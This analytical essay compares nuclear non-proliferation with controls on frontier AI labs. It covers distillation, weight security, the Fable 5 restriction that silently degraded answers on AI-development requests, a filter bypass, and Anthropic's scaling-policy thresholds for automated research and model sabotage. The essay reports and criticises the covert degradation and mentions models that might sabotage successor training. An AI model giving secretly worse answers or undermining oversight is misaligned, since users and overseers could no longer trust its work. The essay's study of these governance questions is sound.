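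International courts have strengthened the wording of the disarmament duty but have not enforced it. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and also conclude them. The judges split evenly on whether using nuclear weapons is lawful, and the president's casting vote decided the matter. The court held that their use would generally be unlawful but could not say whether this applied in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one set no timetable.

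The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, tried to turn the opinion into an enforceable duty. In 2014 it filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and the other six did not consent to be sued. In October 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed between the parties when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split 8 to 8 in the British case, so the president again cast the deciding vote, and 9 to 7 in the other two. The court never considered whether any of the nine had broken its obligations.

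### The defence of the treaty

Defenders judge the treaty by the number of states with nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15 to 25 countries would have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, harshly criticizes the nuclear powers but calls the record on non-proliferation impressive by historical standards. Jim Walsh, an MIT security researcher quoted by Axios (2018), called the treaty the most successful public policy push of the 20th century.

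It is uncertain how much of this the treaty caused. Kennedy's forecast expressed a fear and may have been too high from the beginning. Some states went without nuclear weapons because a nuclear-armed ally protected them or because a bomb cost too much. States that did not want weapons were also the most likely to sign. The broadcaster KQED credits the treaty with 16 countries' decisions to abandon budding programmes, but its figure does not account for countries that would have stopped anyway. Still, the treaty made cheating easier to detect and gave suppliers a common reason to refuse sales, so it probably deserves a good part of the credit.

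Defenders also argue that fewer holders mean less danger, even if the existing arsenals grow. Each additional nuclear-armed state adds a government that might misread a warning or lose control of a weapon, and a possible conflict with every existing holder. Nine states form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, and 25 would form 300. The pairs are far from equally dangerous, since Britain and France, for example, are very unlikely to fight. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that a slow spread might make war less likely, because nuclear-armed states would be more careful with one another, but most governments have preferred not to take that risk.

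A war between the two states with the largest nuclear arsenals would still be the worst case, and the size and readiness of those arsenals affect how destructive it could become. Limiting the number of nuclear-armed states can reduce the ways a nuclear war could start, which can be worthwhile even if it does little about existing arsenals.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties review the treaty about every five years. The eleventh review conference closed in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome document. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed.

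The immediate cause of the 2026 NPT Review Conference's failure to reach consensus was a dispute over Iran, a state without nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president saw no consensus and did not put the document forward. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) compares this to the deadlocks over single regional issues in 2015 and 2022, and argues that such issues should be kept from dominating the conferences.

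That explains why the text failed, but the nuclear powers had already removed much of what it would have required of them. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to strike out specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the drafts and shows that negotiators removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals, a successor to the last US–Russian limits (which had expired in February) and a halt to producing material for bombs. They also dropped or diluted the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. Instead of negotiations, the final draft called for "constructive dialogue" that could facilitate future talks.

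The five agreed on little else. In 2020 the United States accused China of a secret test and proposed talks among all the nuclear powers. China dismissed the proposal as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to pass its responsibilities to others. (By the estimates above, Russia's total inventory is slightly larger.) Their cooperation on the deletions shows that even rivals who distrust one another can share an interest in avoiding limits on themselves.

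Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned them afterwards that non-proliferation and disarmament are "two sides of the same coin", and that they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises if they did not keep their own. So far the treaty has survived much better than this warning suggests. It has 191 parties by the UN's count, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. But resentment may weaken cooperation long before states leave, for instance by making them less willing to accept tougher inspections.

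### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

The nuclear case shows that a non-proliferation regime can achieve its aim without restraining the existing nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could have stopped every new state from getting the bomb without removing one Soviet or American warhead. An AI lab's safeguards against theft and copying can likewise succeed without slowing the lab's own research.

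Most frontier AI labs are private firms, whereas nuclear powers are states. Nobody could make the United States or the Soviet Union accept a limit, and the Marshall Islands could not even get most of the nuclear powers into court. But a government can inspect, fine or close a company on its own territory without the company's consent, so limiting an incumbent should be easier in AI, at least within one country. Limits across borders would still depend on consent, because neither the United States nor China can legislate for labs in the other country.

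Keeping AI from newcomers is harder than keeping nuclear weapons from them. Plutonium is difficult to produce, and inspectors can detect when some is missing. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, then make more copies at almost no cost. Inspectors would have more success counting the large clusters of chips that train and run models, which, like enrichment plants, are expensive and difficult to hide.

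AI labs have also made no bargain with everyone else. Non-nuclear-weapon states agreed to their restrictions in exchange for promises, however vague, and can confront the nuclear powers with those promises at each review. A lab's rivals did not consent when it blocked them from its models, and the lab promised them nothing in return. They therefore have less reason to respect the restriction, and they have no equivalent of Article VI to invoke against the lab.

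The treaty's fixed date would also make little sense for AI. A bomb built in 1966 would still count as a nuclear weapon today, but a frontier model can become ordinary within a year or two, so rules on AI would need a threshold that moved. AI models can also help to build their successors, which warheads cannot do, so exempting incumbents could widen their lead more quickly in AI than it did in nuclear weapons.

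## Controls on outsiders: distillation, model access and theft of weights

AI companies protect their best models by detecting distillation, forbidding customers from building competing models, refusing service to some countries and customers, and guarding the weights against theft. Governments add export controls, mostly on the chips used to train and run models.

| Control | What it blocks | How it works | Who can carry on as before |
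|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of distillation | Mass collection of a model's answers to train another model | Software looks for suspicious requests, then refuses them or passes them to a weaker model | The lab, which can distil its own models |
| Terms of service | Use of a model to build a competitor | A contract, which the lab can enforce by closing accounts or suing | The lab and anyone it gives permission |
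| Regional and customer bans | All use by certain countries, companies or people | Checks on location, ownership or identity | The lab and its approved customers |
| Weight security | Theft of the model itself | Limits on who can read the weights and how fast data can leave | Staff with permission, with some inconvenience |
| Export controls | Foreign purchases of advanced chips, or foreign access to a named technology | Government licences and orders | Usually, every lab in the exporting country |

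### How each control works

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early example of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer can keep reusing the answers after its account is closed, so a defence has to work while the requests are still coming in.

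Distillers tend to send many requests that cover one skill systematically, which most customers have no reason to do. Fable 5 has classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests, to detect distillation attempts. A flagged request goes to a weaker model or gets no answer. Some honest customers also send thousands of similar requests, for instance to test a product, so stricter classifiers will flag more of their requests too.

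Distillation is not in itself illegal, but customers who use it to build a rival model break the provider's terms of service. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. Contracts mainly restrain customers who intend to honor them. Anthropic gives this as a reason for adding a technical filter, which also works against "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

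Regional and customer bans are blunter because they block all uses, including those unrelated to AI research. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has refused companies majority-owned by firms based in unsupported countries. A lab can instead choose its customers one by one, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer filters, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software.

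A company's other controls don't work on a stolen copy of a model's weights, so they all depend on keeping the weights secure. Labs limit which people and programs can read the weights, and how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If the weights fill two terabytes and the system lets out one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. Anthropic announced a limit of this kind in May 2025. Even so, its system card for Mythos 5 says that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting at the model's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such states were making this a priority.

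Weight security is the only company control likely to slow the lab's own staff, who may need a colleague's approval to access the weights. Present levels of security probably slow them only slightly. Stopping a determined state from stealing the weights might require moving research to isolated computers, which would slow staff more.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the rules have limited Chinese labs' computing power, and the labs "talk about it all the time". In November 2026 the US government said it would tighten the rules again. Like the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, they do not restrict the exporting country's own companies. They may help American labs a little, because chips that manufacturers cannot sell in China are available to other buyers.

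Tighter chip controls give Chinese labs more to gain from distillation, which in turn makes the controls less effective. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

### How much distillation explains

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, in a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the charge specific in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

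The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the US agencies' allegations against each company. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also criticised the well-known claim that DeepSeek spent $5.6 million on training one model, because the figure left out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

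The agencies accept that distillation is common in the industry, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes, but object to its scale and targeting. They call it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". China's embassy dismissed the accusations as an attack on the country's AI development. In an earlier statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies distil from American models but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers in turn now build products on open Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download.

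People with access to the evidence disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since the US account strengthens the case for sanctions and the second account gives the Chinese teams more credit.

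The argument intensified when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. The advisory alleges that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for its Kimi series. But The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the broadcaster DW that talent, infrastructure and resources deserved much of the credit. The dates also suggest that Fable 5 played a limited role. The public could use it for only about 18 days before K3 came out, so its answers could have contributed only to the last stages of training, whereas the older American models had been available for much longer.

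Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), published before K3, roughly estimates how much of a tenfold compute disadvantage distillation can make up for. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. Student models trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters (individual weights) and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distilled models may also do worse outside the benchmarks their developers targeted, and reasoning skills usually require a lot of trial-and-error training too.

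If distillation saves followers a factor of three, it cuts a tenfold disadvantage to a little over threefold. A perfect defence against distillation would restore the full gap and set followers back considerably. The leading lab would still have the same chips, staff and models for its own research.

### The Claude Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The launch post listed filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A fourth restriction appeared only in the 319-page system card, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to it the next day. Anthropic had limited Claude's effectiveness on "requests targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development" because recent models could "accelerate their own development". The card's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest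 stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design.

With the other three filters, a flagged user got an answer from a weaker model and a notice saying so. With this one, Fable 5 would keep answering but less well, and the user would not know. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the user's request before it reached the model, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small part of its weights. The company estimated the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

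Anthropic said in the system card that it was concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. But the reason it gave for the restriction was concern about developers without matching safeguards. If the overall pace were the danger, Anthropic's own use of the model would add to it, perhaps more than most customers' use. The system card gives examples of Anthropic's use, including an investigation of a new way to steer a model.

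People in many parts of the AI community objected, some of them to the secrecy. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it, and users could not report mistaken blocks they did not know about. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to filter cybersecurity and biology requests but called the AI-development measure the damaging part of the safety story. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupted its replies "purely to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals".

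Other objections would apply to an open restriction too. Much technical safety research involves training models or studying their internals, so a filter could mistake it for frontier development. Several safety researchers said they could not tell whether their projects would trigger the measure, and hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Critics also complained that a few people at one company were deciding who could use the best available tool for AI research. If the tool speeds up that research, withholding it makes it harder for academics, open-source developers and rival labs to catch up, and leaves more power with the company that has it.

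Anthropic backed down within two days, making the restriction visible and apologising for "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, which had let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few mistaken blocks. Flagged requests in Anthropic's apps now go to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next-best public model, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

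Anthropic kept the restriction after making it visible, though Willison would have preferred the company to drop it entirely. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the secrecy a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, some of them perhaps competitive, for not wanting others to build frontier models with Fable 5. The visible version also had a drawback for users. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch quickly, and promised to improve the precision later. The estimate of 0.03% of traffic was for the hidden version, so the visible one may catch more.

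In September the three US agencies suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web pointed out that ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers would get worse answers and could not find out. The same objection had forced Anthropic to abandon a similar approach in June, though the agencies' proposal is aimed at copying a model's answers, not at asking it for help with research.

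It is unclear whether the restriction on frontier AI development still applies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2, released in November, as having strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The summary in the September system card for Fable 5.1 refers to high-risk areas "such as" those two. Neither description shows whether the restriction still applies, because the launch post for Fable 5 omitted it while it was in force. The terms of service still ban building competing models without permission.

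The Fable 5 restriction fails the test set by the three questions in the first section because it does not apply to Anthropic's own use. It does take an input away from rivals, but a rival whose request goes to Opus 4.8 loses only the difference between two good models, and a rival with a strong model of its own may lose almost nothing. Nobody could rely on the restriction to last either, since Anthropic rewrote it in two days when customers objected.

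### An export control that reached inside a lab

On 12 June, the day after Anthropic's reversal, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the US law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to frontier models.

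The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it. The company found in tests that several weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

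Although the order was meant to keep a model from outsiders, it comes closer to an internal limit than any other control described here. It took the best available model away from some of the lab's own researchers, and the company had to comply against its wishes. The effect was probably modest, because the order lasted 18 days, left American employees free to use the models, and did not cover Opus 4.8 or Anthropic's other models. It was not designed to slow research, and an order based on nationality would be a strange tool for that purpose, since the slowdown would depend on how many foreigners a lab employs. It does show that a government can restrict a lab's internal use of a model at very short notice.

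### Howard's opposite rule

Jeremy Howard proposed barring the leading lab from using its own best model for frontier work, so that being ahead would not help it get further ahead. He was responding to the original Fable 5 restriction, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. Howard accused Anthropic of choosing "the opposite of the safe path". He argued that by keeping its top model for its own research and hindering everyone else's, the company would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power.

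But the frontier could keep advancing. Suppose lab A has the best model and lab B is slightly behind. The rule lets B use A's model for research, and B builds a better model with its help. B is now the leader and must stop using its new model for research, while A may start using it. The two labs could keep overtaking each other this way indefinitely. The rule would stop the frontier from advancing only if no follower had the chips and skill to use the leader's model to build a better one.

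The rule would still slow AI development somewhat. If the leading lab also has the most chips and the strongest researchers, the rule keeps the best model away from the people who could do most with it. It would also weaken the incentive to lead, because a lab would be spending heavily on a research tool that its competitors could use but it could not. This weaker incentive might slow frontier development more than the ban itself.

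Howard's rule passes the first question, which the Fable 5 restriction failed, because it applies to the lab's own use. On the second, it removes an input, but only the difference between the lab's best model and the best one it may still use. As Howard proposed it, the rule fails the third question because the leading lab has to agree to it. A binding version would also need a ranking that covered unreleased models, or a lab could keep its best model off the list by never releasing it. The rule still has some force as a test of whether a leading lab that says it wants to slow down is sincere.

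### Can a protected lead buy caution?

Controls on outsiders might still slow a lab indirectly. A lab with rivals close behind may fear that it will lose first place if it spends an extra month on testing. If the rivals cannot copy its model, steal its weights or buy enough chips, it has more room to be careful. IFP's case for stronger controls, described in the first section, rests on this idea.

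If a lab is six months ahead and unwilling to let its lead fall below four, it can delay by two months. If better controls extend the lead to nine months, it can delay by five. The controls therefore allow up to three more months of caution, which could be enough for a thorough round of safety tests. The lab can use those months only once, although its lead will grow again if the controls keep slowing its rivals.

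Fewer rivals should also make it easier to agree on a slowdown. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is about 73% for three labs and about 35% for ten. In practice, one lab's defection would encourage others, so the chances are not independent and a large group is even more fragile. A lab may also be more willing to promise a delay if it knows that no newcomer can use the time to overtake everyone.

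Chip controls and bans on Chinese customers don't slow American competitors, and the strongest American labs can use their own models if a rival cuts them off. If the pressure on Anthropic comes mostly from OpenAI and Google, holding back Chinese labs will relieve only part of it. Holding them back could even make an international slowdown harder to negotiate. DW reports that Beijing has called American threats of sanctions and model bans "technological bullying", and a government that sees the controls as a plan to keep it permanently behind has little reason to help preserve the American lead.

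A lab can also use a longer lead to accelerate its research and move further ahead. Epoch AI expects that frontier companies will increasingly be able to widen the gap by running more of the best AI systems on their own research, even if their advantage in compute stays the same. A lab might also use the time to win customers or raise money for more chips, neither of which would delay the next model.

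There is little evidence so far that protection leads to restraint. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress nearly doubled in the year to October 2026, during which the company added the filters against distillation and frontier AI development. Its rivals were close throughout, so this is not a fair test of what it would do with a secure lead. A closer test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with the bomb. It proposed international control in 1946 but kept building bombs after the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and its stockpile grew from a few weapons to well over a hundred.

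A protected lead therefore makes caution easier but does not require it. Turning the extra months into a delay takes something else, such as a law or Anthropic's written promise to hold back under some conditions if it is ahead.

### Why a lab in a hurry would want the same controls

Labs also have a commercial reason to keep rivals away from their best models. A company might spend a year and several billion dollars on a model that doubles what its researchers can do. If it sells unrestricted access, a competitor gets the same doubling for the price of a subscription. The competitor can then combine the model with ideas the first company doesn't have, and may build a better successor.

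This fast-follower problem is a different threat from distillation. Epoch AI argues that copying a leader's innovations or training on its model's answers mainly helps a developer catch up, and that it must innovate faster to have a chance of overtaking. A model that does AI research can help it do so. As such models improve, a lab has more to lose from a competitor that uses its model to run experiments than from one that collects its answers, which gives the lab a reason to restrict use of its model for frontier AI development as a separate category, as Anthropic did.

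Restricting that use also costs little in lost sales. If Anthropic's original estimate was roughly right, the company limited service on about three requests in every ten thousand. Withholding a model altogether costs far more, but half of those who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected labs to withhold models capable of AI research.

Anthropic can sincerely worry about careless rivals and also profit from holding them back. Profit also gives a lab a reason to maintain these controls without being forced to. But a lab that intended to go as fast as it could would adopt the same filters, contracts and security measures as one that intended to slow down, so outsiders can't tell from the controls alone which kind of lab they are dealing with.

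## What company safety policies require when models can automate research

Outsiders who cannot judge a lab's intentions from its filters can read its published frontier safety policy, which states the precautions the company promises to take when its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all list automated AI research among those capabilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework, but each company chooses its own thresholds and responses.

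### Anthropic's two triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, which was still the current version when the company updated its policy page on 2 December. Under the policy, Anthropic can cross the threshold for automated research in two ways.

One way Anthropic crosses the threshold is if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could replace them for $5 billion a year would count. Allowing the higher cost means the threshold also covers models that could replace the staff but would not yet be worth the money.

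The other is what Anthropic calls dramatic acceleration. This requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to further acceleration if it continues.

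The policy uses an example to explain what it means by doubled progress. In a baseline year, training compute grows 3× and algorithms become 3× more efficient, for a combined 9× "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress fits two baseline years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81×, rather than 18×. If the lab cannot get chips any faster than before, compute still grows only 3×, so algorithms must become 27× more efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. The policy therefore distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

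The same arithmetic shows how hard the threshold is to measure. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its old pace would correspond to about 65× a year, and the estimate's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would correspond to a range of 27× to about 470×. The conversion is only illustrative because METR measured benchmark scores, not effective compute, but the range is too wide to determine whether a lab is above or below 81×.

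### The July revision

After a question came up about the earlier wording, Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is no faster than before, however much of the research AI does.

Suppose a lab used to make 100 units of progress a year. As the easy ideas run out, its researchers might manage only 40 without AI tools. If the tools bring the total back up to 100, the lab is moving two and a half times as fast as it would without them. That satisfies the comparison with the expected rate but not the one with the fastest rate observed, because 100 only matches the old pace. The lab would cross the threshold only when its total reached 200.

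Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI's help only offsets the growing difficulty of research, progress will most likely continue at the same pace. The test is sensible for that purpose, but it is poor at detecting the other danger that Toner and colleagues described, that people come to understand and control less of the research. If its pace of progress stayed the same, a lab could hand 90% of its research to AI agents without crossing either trigger, since the other 10% would still need people.

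Another part of the policy covers some of that gap by addressing AI systems that a lab relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work, for example by interfering with how their successors are trained. Anthropic responds to this risk by publishing reports that describe its models' tendencies and its monitoring, which again does not limit the pace of development. The company concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with milder responses, but it has not done so.

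### What crossing the threshold requires

The policy lists five things that Anthropic will do on its own account, whatever its rivals do:

- It will complete ambitious "moonshot" security research aimed at stopping the best-resourced attackers. This is an anti-proliferation safeguard.
- It will log all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from Claude's published constitution. This is an oversight measure.
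- It will run systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour and tendencies, partly by examining the model's internal workings. This is also oversight.
- It will get better at finding jailbreaks, the tricks that users employ to get past a model's filters, than all the participants in its bug bounty programme put together. Since the filters restrict customers, this is a safeguard too.
- It will publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outside expert. This is oversight.

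These five projects each apply to Anthropic or its products, but none is an internal limit. The company could complete them all without postponing an experiment or giving up any chips, apart from the staff and computing power the projects themselves use.

Under the policy, Anthropic does not have to wait for the verdict of outside reviewers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, first approve the report and any development plans that depend on it. The outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board considers the report, but even then the policy would not stop research during the review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a review before a model's internal deployment.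 That review could cause some delay, but the policy sets no minimum length for it.

Anthropic also recommends a much more demanding list to the whole industry. At the same threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that no group of users, even one backed by a leading state, could cause a catastrophe with its models or with stolen weights. It should be able to argue the same about its own employees, including the chief executive. It should also show that the models have not acquired dangerous goals, using evidence the models could not have manipulated. A lab that held back until it could make these arguments might wait a long time. Anthropic uses these recommendations to guide its planning but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

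### The promise to delay when ahead

Anthropic promises a delay only in Appendix A of the policy, and that promise depends on what competitors do. The appendix's central term, "highly capable," describes a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the industry-wide list, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

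The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can already make such an argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it does. A third clause covers a single precaution that a rival has adopted and Anthropic could copy at similar cost. In that case, Anthropic promises a significant effort to adopt it, but not necessarily a delay.

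These conditions leave out the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The first promise does not apply if a rival is six weeks behind, and the second does not apply if even one rival is careless. Uncertainty also makes delay less likely, because the first promise applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else is close. It will seldom have that evidence, since labs keep their best internal models secret. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information and have to use its best judgment.

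Anthropic makes that judgment itself. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, both co-founders, make the final decision on the risk assessment and the plans that follow. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other labs create the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its sale of shares, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, while the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

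The board can also rewrite the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the company could lawfully drop the promise on the day it became binding.

Appendix A therefore satisfies the first two of the three questions in the opening section but not the last. It covers Anthropic's own research and could delay it, perhaps for months, but only as long as Anthropic agrees. Staff can report breaches anonymously, at least 200 employees see each unredacted Risk Report, and the policy forbids retaliation. These provisions make it more embarrassing to ignore the promise, but they don't give anyone the power to enforce it.

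### How the commitments changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was stricter in form. It divided models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This was an internal limit on paper, but Anthropic could revise it, and every later version has also allowed revision. The earlier versions mentioned that rivals might not make similar commitments.

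The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 the company split that threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The higher level was the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling. If a model crossed the lower level, the company had to write an affirmative case, a document setting out the main dangers from models with goals of their own and how the company had reduced them.

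On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out confidently, and that the assessments required were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research and no general promise to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, for example, but laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had arrived before the results did. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more concerned with competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged that it was not currently possible to secure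 systems against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the upper safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. That is a fair point, and weakening a policy openly is better than doing it covertly. But the company had reached only one demanding upgrade under the old policy, the third safety level in May 2025, and had met it at reasonable cost. It dropped its promise to pause before that promise had required any sacrifice, so nobody found out whether the company would have kept it.

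### The threshold Anthropic declared crossed

In the months after the rewrite, Anthropic gradually moved from denying that it had reached the new threshold to declaring that it had. Its February risk report rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report rated the risk as "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests.

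The public text of that report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate a factor of 1.97, or about 76× in the arithmetic of the policy's example. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic had crossed it, based on METR's later assessment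 and the policy.

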